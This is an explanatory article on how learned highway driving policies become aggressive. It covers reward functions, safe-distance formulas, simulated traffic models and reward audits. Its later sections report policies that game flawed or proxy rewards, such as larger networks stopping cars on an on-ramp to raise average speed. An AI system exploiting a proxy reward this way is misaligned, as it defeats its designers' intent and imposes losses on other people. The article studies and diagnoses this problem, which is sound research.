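# Detecting and correcting overly aggressive behaviour in learned highway driving policies

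## What counts as aggressive driving, and how a policy learns to drive

A driving policy is the part of an automated car that decides what to do next. It takes in the car's speed and lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and returns a decision about steering, speed or lane. In a learned policy, a training program adjusts the numbers inside a function, usually a neural network, until the function does well by some measure of success. The driving style results from this training rather than from rules written by engineers, and sometimes the policy speeds, follows too closely or pushes into gaps that are too small. Work on this problem combines machine learning with traffic engineering, which had formulas for following and overtaking long before anyone trained a policy, and with attempts to express a driver's legal duty of care mathematically.

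### Learning from reward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical highway driving policy. The basic two-lane version takes 29 numbers as input, most of them the positions, speeds and headings of the car and four neighbours, one ahead and one behind in each lane. It chooses among five actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down, move one lane left, or move one lane right. Ordinary control software then turns the chosen action into steering and throttle.

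The policy acquires its preferences by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It drives, nearly always in a simulator, and after every decision a reward function, a formula that the designers choose, gives the moment a score. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, the sum of all future scores with later ones counting for less:

$$J = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

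The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.9 and one decision per second, a crash ten seconds away weighs about a third as much as a crash now.

Yan and colleagues use a form of Q-learning, a common method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Each step of experience moves the old estimate a little way, set by a learning rate α, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

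$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

The trained policy takes the action with the highest estimated future reward. Safety and courtesy affect its choices only through the reward r. If high rewards tend to follow tailgating, the estimate for tailgating rises.

The default reward in highway-env, a small free simulator popular with researchers, shows how much this matters. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Highway*, the policy receives −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 m/s, the full amount at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h) and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lanes. There is no penalty for changing lanes. The Farama Foundation's source code adds these terms and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. No term depends on the distance to the car ahead. A car doing 30 m/s in the right-hand lane gets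 the maximum reward whether it is 60 m or 5 m behind the next car, so the policy can learn caution only from crashes during training. Speed is a proxy reward here, standing in for the good driving that the designers want, and a policy can earn it while driving badly. With some weights, a reward function can even favour crashing.

Yan and colleagues instead reward the car's speed as a fraction of a desired speed, but only while the car keeps a safe distance. Otherwise the reward is zero, so the car that earned full marks at 5 m would earn nothing here. The safe distance applies to the vehicle ahead in steady driving and to all four neighbouring vehicles during a lane change.

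Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that most reward functions for lane changing and overtaking penalise collisions or short distances and reward speed or progress, often with smaller terms for comfort and traffic rules. Designers usually set the weights of these terms by hand, and those weights determine how much safety margin the policy will give up for a little more speed.

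### Learning from recorded drivers

Imitation learning uses no reward function. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained three policies this way on highD, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. For the simplest policy, they extracted about 1.7 million training examples. Each example pairs 48 numbers describing the car and up to seven neighbouring vehicles with the human driver's forward and sideways acceleration at that moment. They then trained a network to predict these accelerations by minimising its squared error, a method called behaviour cloning.

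A cloned policy copies the habits in its data. If the recorded drivers kept half a second behind the car in front, that gap counts as correct under the error measure, which does not mark it as dangerous.

Copying human drivers can also produce a policy that crashes often. When Jiang and colleagues tested three cloned drivers in simulated traffic, the simplest had a crash rate of 63% and the best 45%. Three hand-written driving formulas fitted to the same recordings had crash rates of at most 0.06%. The usual explanation for such failures in cloned drivers is that small errors carry the car into situations that no recorded driver encountered, so the network has no example to copy. A dangerously short gap may therefore come from copying an aggressive driver or from a mistake, and the two need different remedies.

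### Measuring aggression

Aggressive driving gains speed or position by leaving too little safety margin or by forcing others to brake or yield. *Using Graph-Theoretic Machine Learning to Predict Human Driver Behavior* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2021) adopts a definition in which "aggressive" is an overall label for a mixture of speeding, overtaking, sudden lane changes and weaving, while "conservative" covers slow driving and staying in lane. Under this definition, aggression has to be judged from several measurements, because each one misses some aggressive behaviour.

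| Quantity | How to compute it | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over the limit | Own speed minus the limit | Ignores the traffic around the car |
| Time headway | Gap to the car in front divided by own speed, in seconds | Ignores how fast the gap is shrinking |
| Time to collision | Gap divided by closing speed, in seconds | Has no value when the speeds match, however small the gap |
| Braking forced on others | Deceleration of the car behind after a cut-in, in m/s² | Depends on how the other driver reacts |
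| Lane changes | Number per kilometre, and the gaps ahead and behind at each one | A nearby exit may require several |
| Jerk | Rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³ | Tracks comfort more than danger; a smooth tailgater does well |

A car travelling at 30 m/s, 15 m behind another doing 25 m/s, has a time headway of 15 / 30 = 0.5 s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the time to collision, if neither car changes speed, is 15 / 5 = 3 s. If the leader speeds up to 30 m/s, the gap stops closing and there is no longer a time to collision, but the headway is still 0.5 s and the follower is still tailgating. If the same car is instead 60 m behind a lorry doing 10 m/s, its headway is a comfortable 2 s, but the time to collision is again 3 s.

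### Aggressive, assertive, illegal

A driver can break the law without endangering anyone or being aggressive. Driving a few km/h over the limit on an empty motorway, for example, is an offence but hardly aggressive. Squeezing into a tight gap is aggressive even well below the speed limit.

Assertive driving is harder to tell apart from aggression, because both affect other people. An assertive driver takes the right of way when entitled to it and uses an adequate gap promptly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), considers a rule that a careful car must never disturb anyone, so it may change lanes only if all the others could carry on exactly as before. The paper rejects this rule as over-cautious for most societies, since a car that obeyed it would block traffic. It is therefore normal to make the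 driver behind ease off the accelerator, but not to make that driver brake hard.

RSS starts from five common-sense rules, two of which help separate acceptable driving from aggressive driving. One forbids reckless cut-ins. The other, "Right-of-way is given, not taken", means that a car may not force its way through even when it has priority. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2016 collision on a city street in which a Google car was changing lanes on the assumption that a bus driver would yield, but the bus driver accelerated.

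### A formula for the safe distance

RSS puts a number on "too little margin" for following another car. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which the rear car can still stop in time if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The definition assumes the worst case within stated limits, including that the rear car accelerates during its reaction time and only then begins to brake.

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 \;+\; \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} \;-\; \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

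Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time. The strongest acceleration the rear car may apply during that time is $a_{\text{accel}}$, and the braking it is sure to manage afterwards is $b_{\text{own}}$. The hardest braking to expect from the front car is $b_{\text{lead}}$. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the reaction time at its original speed, and the second is the extra distance from accelerating. The third is the rear car's braking distance from its slightly higher speed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward before it stops. If the total is negative, the safe distance is zero.

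With a reaction time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time, follower braking of 6 m/s² and leader braking of 8 m/s², the required gap for the two cars above is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 39.1, or about 56 m. The actual gap is 15 m. If the leader braked at 8 m/s² and the follower reacted as in the formula, they would collide about 1.5 s later, with the follower still travelling some 12 m/s (43 km/h) faster than the leader. The earlier time to collision of 3 s was too long for this case because it was calculated with neither car braking.

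The rear car is not necessarily at fault when the gap falls below the safe distance, because another driver may have just cut in. RSS then requires a proper response, which means that after the reaction time the rear car must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The paper proves that a car which always responds this way never hits the one in front, provided the leader does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. A similar formula covers sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when two cars are too close in both directions at once. A test that counts every moment below the safe distance against a policy will penalize it for other drivers' cut-ins.

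### The simulated traffic around the policy

A policy in training needs other cars to drive among, and researchers mostly generate them with two formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model handles following. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce jams on German freeways. In its usual form it sets a car's acceleration to

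$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first part in the bracket accelerates the car towards its desired speed $v_0$, and the exponent δ, normally 4, controls how the acceleration fades as the car nears that speed. The second part brakes the car when the gap s is shorter than the desired gap s*. The desired gap depends on a standstill distance $s_0$, a time headway T and an addition that grows with the closing speed Δv. The car's maximum acceleration is a, and its comfortable braking is b. Treiber and colleagues give typical values of 120 km/h for the desired speed, 1.6 s for the headway, 2 m for the standstill distance, 0.73 m/s² for acceleration and 1.67 m/s² for braking.

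With these values, the driver in the worked case would want a gap of about 118 m. At 15 m, the formula gives a braking rate of roughly 45 m/s², several times what a road car can achieve, so this driver would have slowed down long before the gap became that small. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the desired gap is 50 m, somewhat more than the 39 m that the RSS formula gives with the braking values used above.

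Lane changes come from MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". As the Farama Foundation's page *Behavior* sets it out, a simulated car changes lane if two conditions hold. The new follower must not have to brake harder than a limit $b_{\text{safe}}$, and the change must be worth it:

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\bigl[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\bigr] \ge \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

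The letters c, n and o stand for the car itself, its new follower and its old follower. Each bracket holds that vehicle's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before, and $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ is the smallest gain that justifies the change. The politeness factor p sets the weight given to the effects on the two followers. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) interprets a positive p as altruism, zero as egoism and a negative value as aggressiveness, since a driver with negative p gains from slowing others down. The abstract of *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* also describes a "pushy" driver, who gets a slower car ahead to move out of the way.

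In these models, a driver's settings determine how aggressive it is. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formulas for a "Hotshot" and a "Defensive" driver but varies how readily each accepts a short braking distance and a tight lane change. Across 1,200 simulated runs of each, the Hotshots scored better on speed but crashed substantially more often.

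The surrounding traffic also affects how aggressively a policy can drive without consequences. The default cars in highway-env have a comfortable acceleration of 3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 5 m/s², about four and three times the values used by Treiber and colleagues. Such cars may nearly always make room for a policy that cuts in, but human drivers may do so less often.

highway-env itself is deliberately simple: by default, a straight four-lane road, fifty other vehicles, one decision per second and forty seconds per run. SUMO is a traffic simulator for whole road networks, and its cars commonly follow the Krauß model, a relative of the formulas above in which each car drives as fast as its limits and a computed safe speed allow. nuPlan is different in kind. It combines a large body of recorded real driving, mostly from cities, with a simulator that puts a policy into the recorded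 scenes, so results from it carry over to motorways only with care.

### Why no single threshold settles the matter

A cut-off for aggressive driving based on the safe-distance formula depends heavily on the values assumed. For the same two cars at the same speeds, increasing the reaction time from 0.5 s to 1 s raises the safe distance from 56 m to 77 m. With the reaction time kept at 0.5 s, better brakes on the rear car (8 m/s² instead of 6) lower the distance from 56 m to 36 m, while a wet road that halves the braking of both cars raises it to 97 m. The least certain input is the leader's braking, which the car behind cannot know. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that a very cautious value leads to extremely defensive driving, and that at the extreme the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it stood still. The paper proposes that regulators set the values,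 with different ones for humans and machines, and for dry and icy roads.

Human driving data do not supply the missing number either. Jiang and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to the motorway recordings, and their estimates, converted to seconds, give a median headway setting of about 0.4 s, a quarter of the textbook value. This figure may be unreliable, because they held the acceleration and braking settings at textbook values and the headway estimate may have shifted to compensate. The estimated spread between drivers also depends on the car-following formula. On recordings from the same motorways, the standard deviation of preferred speeds is 5.5 m/s under one formula and 1.2 m/s under another. Norms also differ between places. Chandra and colleagues, who tested their method on traffic from the United States, India, China and Singapore, object that automated cars do not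 adapt to local custom, and they cite a Tesla that held up the lane behind it while waiting for an excessively large gap. Some manufacturers now let the owner choose a driving style.

Researchers therefore choose their own cut-offs, and a policy that counts as safe with a minimum headway of one second may fail with a minimum of two. This makes "unsafe" rates from different studies hard to compare. Comparisons are more reliable when they use the same measures in the same traffic, either for a policy before and after a change or for a policy and the human drivers around it.

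## What reward functions imply before any training

Anyone with a reward function's formula can calculate how it scores a drive without training a policy. Adding up the rewards along a careful drive and along a reckless one shows which of the two training will favour. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) built eight sanity checks on this idea and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. The results therefore describe an earlier generation of reward functions. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers more closely: two on highway driving, one on a racing game and seven on city streets and junctions. Only one of the ten described its learning task in full, so they had to ask the other papers' authors for the missing details.

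Four of the checks test for outright faults: rewards for behaviour rather than outcomes, a wrong ranking of two drives, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes. The other four only give warnings about missing terms, terms that count the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

### A crash against a parked car

To check a reward function's ranking, one compares its total rewards for two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total.

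The highway reward that Min, Kim and Huh published in 2019 shows how this happens. At every time step the car receives (v − 40)/40 points for a speed v between 40 and 80 km/h, so it gets one point per step at top speed. Overtaking adds 0.5, a lane change subtracts 0.25 and a collision subtracts 10. Knox and colleagues assume 30 steps per second and a route of 1 km. Under those assumptions, a third of a second at top speed offsets the collision penalty, and the drive that ends in a crash totals about 670 points, against zero for the parked car. The step length is a guess, but even at one step per second the crash would score about 15 points more than the parked car.

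A penalty for lost time can have the same effect. A city-driving reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, also from 2019, subtracts one point for each second and ten for a collision. A car that would otherwise be stuck behind an obstacle for much longer than ten seconds gets a higher reward by driving into it. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, point out that a human driver would wait, and that changing the weights may hide the problem without removing it.

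### From a ranking to a crash rate

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. That alone does not make them safe, because a real policy faces a chance of crashing rather than a certainty. The next check therefore asks how large that chance may be before driving loses to staying parked. At the indifference point the two are equal:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

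G is the total reward of a drive, without discounting, and p is the probability of arriving safely. The crash risk at the indifference point is 1 − p. Since routes differ in length, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length in km}$$

The fraction is the number of successful drives for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half route that the car covers before crashing.

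The strictest of the nine reward functions came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for each change of speed, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. A successful drive of 40 m totals about −31, a parked car −120 and a crash about −2,342. (The appendix lists −516 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but the published result fits the full formula.) Driving and staying parked therefore score the same on average when the probability of success is p = 0.9617, or one crash per 1.02 km. For the other reward function, for crossing junctions, the two score the same at one crash per 0.11 km.

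Knox and colleagues estimated the rate of police-reported crashes among drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. A policy at the LeTS-Drive indifference point would crash 2,000 times as often. None of the nine reward functions set a stricter standard than the teenagers' estimated rate. The human figure is rough and omits minor bumps, while a simulator counts every contact, but neither weakness could account for a factor of 2,000.

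### A worked example

An invented case shows what a crash penalty has to achieve. A drive lasts 40 seconds. Fast driving earns 1.0 per second and cautious driving 0.7, and only the fast car ever crashes. When it does, the crash comes on average halfway, ends the drive and costs a penalty C. If q is the probability of a crash, the expected totals are

$$G_{\text{fast}} = 40(1-q) + (20 - C)\,q = 40 - (20 + C)\,q, \qquad G_{\text{cautious}} = 28$$

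Fast driving has the higher total when q is below 12/(20 + C). The drive covers 1.2 km at 30 m/s, which gives the distances in the last column.

| Crash penalty C | Break-even crash risk per drive | Distance per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1.5 km |
| 10 | 40% | 2.4 km |
| 100 | 10% | 11 km |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 101 km |
| 119,980 | 0.01% | 12,000 km |

A crash penalty of 1 has little effect when the car earns a reward of 1.0 per second, because most of what it loses in a crash is the 20 seconds of reward it would still have collected. Lowering the break-even risk to 1 in 10,000 requires a penalty of about 120,000. Matching human driving requires an even larger one. Knox and colleagues estimate that a sober 16- or 17-year-old drives roughly 75,000 km per crash, which corresponds to a penalty of about 750,000. If the cautious car also crashes occasionally, only the difference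 between the two risks counts, so deterring the same amount of extra risk requires an equally large penalty.

### The default reward of highway-env

The default reward of highway-env is close to the first row of that table. After the Farama Foundation's code rescales the score, a car in the right-hand lane earns 1.0 per second at 30 m/s and 0.73 at 20 m/s. A collision subtracts 0.67 from the reward for that second and ends the run. Over the default 40 seconds, fast driving earns 40 points, slow driving 29.3, and fast driving with a crash halfway 19.3. Fast driving therefore has the higher expected reward until the crash risk reaches about 52% per run, or one crash every 1.7 km.

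This reward narrowly passes the parked-car test. It treats all speeds below 20 m/s as zero, so a stationary car in the right-hand lane would also collect 29.3 points, more than the car that crashes. If staying parked instead means never starting the run, as Knox and colleagues assume for Min's highway task, the parked car earns nothing, which is less than the car that crashes.

The same arithmetic applies to cut-ins. A car held up at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane earns a reward of 0.87 per second, but would earn 0.98 at 30 m/s one lane to the left. Changing lanes therefore gives a higher expected reward unless the manoeuvre has more than about an 11% chance of causing an immediate crash. The reward function does not penalise forcing the car behind to brake.

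Discounting further reduces the reward a car loses by crashing. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, all future reward is worth at most 10 points, however long the road. Fast driving then has a higher expected reward than slow driving up to a crash risk of 3.7% per second, which compounds to 78% over 40 seconds. *MILER* (2026), which presents a policy for driving in unstructured surroundings, uses a discount factor of exactly 1 for a similar reason: a policy with unlimited time to collect reward has less reason to hurry.

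On its rewards page, the Farama Foundation says it rules out negative rewards because a policy might otherwise gain by crashing early to end a losing run. It justifies the rescaling by saying that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true only when all runs last equally long, and a crash cuts a run short. Without the rescaling, fast driving would earn 0.5 points per second, slow driving would earn 0.1, and a crash would subtract 1. A fast drive that was certain to crash halfway would total 9 points, while a slow drive without a crash would total 4. The added constant rewards every second without a crash, and it does more for safety than the collision penalty does.

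The default reward in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, adds 10 for reaching the destination and subtracts 5 for hitting a vehicle, according to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. Progress has a weight of 1.0, so if progress is measured in metres, driving 5 m offsets the crash penalty.

### Rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes

Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, as well as the outcomes that matter. Designers do this because arrivals and crashes are rare, and training is slow when the reward seldom changes. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguable cases in two more. The rewarded behaviours included overtaking, keeping to the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. Rewarding any of these can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from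 an erratic driver, and a bonus for overtaking gives a reckless pass the same reward as a considerate one.

A safe form of shaping exists. It assigns every situation s a potential Φ(s), a measure of how promising the situation is, and pays only for changes in it:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next situation. Over a whole drive the additions cancel, apart from the potential at the start and any left at the end. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that for tasks without an end this leaves the ranking of drives unchanged, provided that the drives begin from the same mix of situations. A Φ that rises with the gap to the car in front may therefore help the policy learn about gaps sooner, but it gives the finished policy no reason to keep a longer gap than the original reward justified. None of the eight closely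 examined papers with shaping separated the shaped part from the true reward or gave any such guarantee.

Sources disagree on whether a reward term for following distance counts as shaping, and this matters a good deal for aggressive driving. Knox and colleagues class a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping. The Farama Foundation deliberately omits such a term and expects the policy to learn safe gaps because the car in front could brake at any time. For this to work, simulated leaders must brake hard often enough during training, and the crash penalty must be large enough. By the figures above, the penalty is too small. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead recommend adding a continuous term for time to collision or headway to the crash penalty. They list a dozen papers whose safety term is only a collision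 penalty, as in highway-env.

Their position seems stronger here. A cut-in that makes another driver brake hard harms that driver even without contact, so a term for forced braking measures an outcome. Knox and colleagues themselves say a driving reward should cover the effects on people in other cars.

### Missing terms and loopholes

If a reward function has no term for an outcome, training neither encourages nor discourages it. Passenger comfort is the usual example, because a reward for progress alone allows violent acceleration. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner name nine papers that leave out comfort. However, Li and colleagues warn in their survey that adding too many terms makes the weights harder to tune and can give training conflicting goals.

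Loopholes are ways of collecting reward that defeat its purpose, such as circling to earn the same progress reward repeatedly. Checking for loopholes usually begins with a trained policy that drives oddly. The designer changes the odd drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then compares the total reward for the two drives. A higher total for the original suggests a loophole. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the 19 papers, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed them. All eight research groups that described their design process had trained a policy, looked at its driving and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. A reward function tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used to tune it.

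### Reward audits since 2021

Later reviews report the same kinds of fault, but it is still an open question what share of current reward functions have the worst ones, such as ranking a crash above a parked car. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found that most papers simply add their reward terms together. They knew of no comprehensive way to validate a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which they considered impractical to carry out by hand for a task as complex as driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the city simulator CARLA, still calls sparse or poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation.

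The checking methods have improved more clearly. Muslimani and colleagues turned the ranking check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of several drives with the ranking by total reward. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In their driving example, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 10% risk of crashing is then worth 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Someone who prefers to stay parked disagrees with the reward function on one of six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so a fairly high score can hide one about safety. In a study of 11 practitioners, participants picked a reward function that trained well 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient, but the task was a simple game, not driving.

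*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used this score to test reward functions written by a language model, Gemini 3. In one task, controlling several automated cars on a simulated highway, the generated rewards scored 0.94 to 1.00 when the stated goal was only a high average speed. They scored 0.17 to 0.27 when the goal was to balance speed against safe distances, and the more detailed of two descriptions gave the lower figure. The language model could express speed as a reward but did much worse on the trade-off that determines how aggressively a car drives. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) adds that generating rewards automatically does not remove the underlying difficulty, because the result still merges several goals into one number.

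Another approach is to check the reward formula exhaustively. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward as a small state machine and uses software to search a model of the car for violations of stated rules, for example that no reward may rise once a situation has become unsafe. The software gives a counterexample for each violation, which the designer can use to correct the reward before training.

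### The objection that large penalties stop a policy from moving

Designers avoid realistic collision penalties because penalties that large can prevent a policy from learning to drive. Early in training, a policy crashes constantly. With C = 120,000, a policy that crashes on half its drives loses about 60,000 points per drive on average, so its best option is to stand still, and a policy that stands still never learns to drive. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that collision penalties can make simulated cars freeze in this way, and recommends enough positive reward early in training. Li, Wu and He (2024), in *Act Better by Timing*, describe the choice as a dilemma between recklessness and excessive caution.

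Knox and colleagues answer that a beginner's difficulty learning under a realistic penalty is a training problem and should not determine what counts as good driving. Designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably. They can also choose a realistic final penalty, begin training with a much smaller one, and increase it as the policy improves. Once the penalty reaches its final value, the smaller starting penalty no longer distorts the ranking of policies.

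Recent systems raise penalties gradually. *MILER* increases them over the first 2% of training, expressly to stop the policy from settling on standing still. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) raises the collision penalty to 2.69 times its initial value while phasing out a reward for progress. Removing both this schedule and a parallel increase in traffic density lowered the success rate in recorded motorway scenes from 96.3% to 83.9%. Because the two were removed together, the effect of the penalty alone is unknown. A factor of 2.69 is also far below the 120,000 in the worked example. Gradual increases help at a modest scale, but these results do not show that they would work up to a realistic penalty.

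### From the best policy to the learned one

Calculations of this kind identify the drive with the highest total reward, but they cannot predict which policy a given algorithm will find. With a penalty of 120,000 and a crash risk of 1 in 10,000, a training run of a few thousand drives may not contain any crashes, and the policy would then learn to drive fast even though the reward function passes the check. Knox and colleagues also note that most papers do not report the total reward their policies achieved, so a reader cannot tell whether frequent crashes come from the reward function or from incomplete learning.

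A reward function that penalises collisions lightly can still produce a policy that seldom crashes. Qiu and colleagues subtract 0.07 points per time step for each m/s of deviation from a car's target speed. A car standing still with a target of 30 m/s loses 2.1 points per step, so it is penalised more for two steps at a standstill than for one step in collision, even at the final collision penalty of 2.69. Yet the trained policy had a vehicle collision rate of only 0.7% in 512 recorded ten-second scenes. It could usually hold its target speed without hitting another vehicle, and the small collision penalty matters only when speed and safety conflict.

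## How policies became aggressive in training experiments

Researchers have to train a policy and watch it drive to find out what behaviour a reward function produces. In simulator experiments, they have traced aggressive driving to badly chosen reward weights, proxy rewards that capable learners exploit, training traffic that is too easy, recordings of human driving, and training against copies of the same policy. Several experiments mix two of these causes.

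### Too much reward for speed

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe the failed versions of their reward function, which most papers leave out. They trained a policy in highway-env with the usual 40-second runs. An early version rewarded the car for every second it kept moving, and the policy avoided crashes but drove too timidly. They then gave a large reward for accelerating or holding top speed. The new policy did nothing but accelerate, and its runs soon ended in collisions. After they cut the speed reward, the policy learned to change lanes to avoid crashes, but it also kept switching between empty lanes. They stopped this by adding a small reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

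The final reward gives 0.5 for accelerating or driving at top speed, 0.3 for driving in the right-hand lane and −1 for a collision. Srinivasan and colleagues judged the resulting driving reasonable, but this reward still scores some drives that crash above some safe ones. At one decision per second, a fast drive in the right-hand lane that ends in a crash after 20 seconds totals 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 points, while a slow 40-second drive in the same lane without a crash totals 0.3 × 40 = 12. The policy probably drove acceptably because a fast drive without a crash earns 32 points, and the traffic usually allowed one. The paper describes the failure but gives neither the original speed weight nor any crash counts, so readers can't tell how much weight was too much.

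Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, give crash counts for a motorway policy with a strong incentive for speed. At each one-second step, their reward subtracts half the squared difference between actual and desired speed, 20 points for a collision or a dangerously short gap, and only 0.01 for a lane change. If the desired speed was 21 m/s, as in their first experiment, the policy lost 25 points for spending two seconds stuck behind a car doing 16 m/s, more than the collision penalty.

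The learned policy crashed in 11 of 400 one-minute runs, and SUMO's built-in driver crashed in none. When the slow cars had a desired speed of 16 m/s and the simulated drivers made no random errors, the learned policy averaged 20.0 m/s and changed lanes about twice per run. The built-in driver averaged 18.4 m/s and changed lanes once every three runs.

Frequent lane changes were not in themselves the problem. In a simpler simulator, Makantasis and colleagues also computed the best possible plan for the same reward, though this method is too slow to use in a car. A car following this plan changed lanes slightly more often than one using the learned policy, but it spent more time at the desired speed and never crashed.

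A penalty can also fail because of the distance at which it starts to apply. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy for a city road with one lane in each direction. They penalised the car for not braking within a fixed distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when this distance was long, but when it was shorter the car could bypass the penalty and learned to break the rules. They solved this by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, so that the ordinary rewards for safe following applied there too.

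### Proxies that stronger learners exploit

A more capable learner can make a flawed reward more harmful. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training policies on a proxy reward and scoring them on the true reward, the one the designers cared about. They varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

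They distinguish three ways for a proxy to go wrong. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. In ontological misspecification, it uses a different quantity to express the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. In scope misspecification, it measures the right thing over too small an area, for example by leaving out congestion on side streets. Four of their nine proxies concern motorway traffic, where the true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration.

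| Type | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| Ontological | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| Scope | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, with a sudden drop |

The clearest case is a motorway with an on-ramp, where the policy controls some of the cars and the Intelligent Driver Model the rest. When average speed was the proxy, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

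When the score is average speed, stopping can score higher than merging, even though the people in the stopped car never arrive. Suppose one car stands still while nineteen others drive at 30 m/s, giving an average of 28.5 m/s. If the car merges and all twenty then drive at 27 m/s, the average is 27 m/s.

The behaviour in this experiment is disregard for another road user's interest rather than speeding, tailgating or cutting in, and the harm comes from a car that does not move. The experiment is relevant to aggressive driving because a policy can learn to impose losses on people when its reward leaves those losses out. The default reward in highway-env likewise leaves out the effect on a driver who has to brake when another car cuts in.

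The merge proxy was unusually poor. Pan and colleagues checked whether proxy and true reward rose and fell together across runs, and this was the only case in which they moved in opposite directions. In other cases the two agreed well, but the true reward still fell. Not every policy went wrong. When they labelled policies to test an automatic detector, leaving out ambiguous ones, they marked 7 of 23 as problematic for the average-speed proxy and 9 of 16 for the scope proxy. Factors other than network size also mattered. Letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

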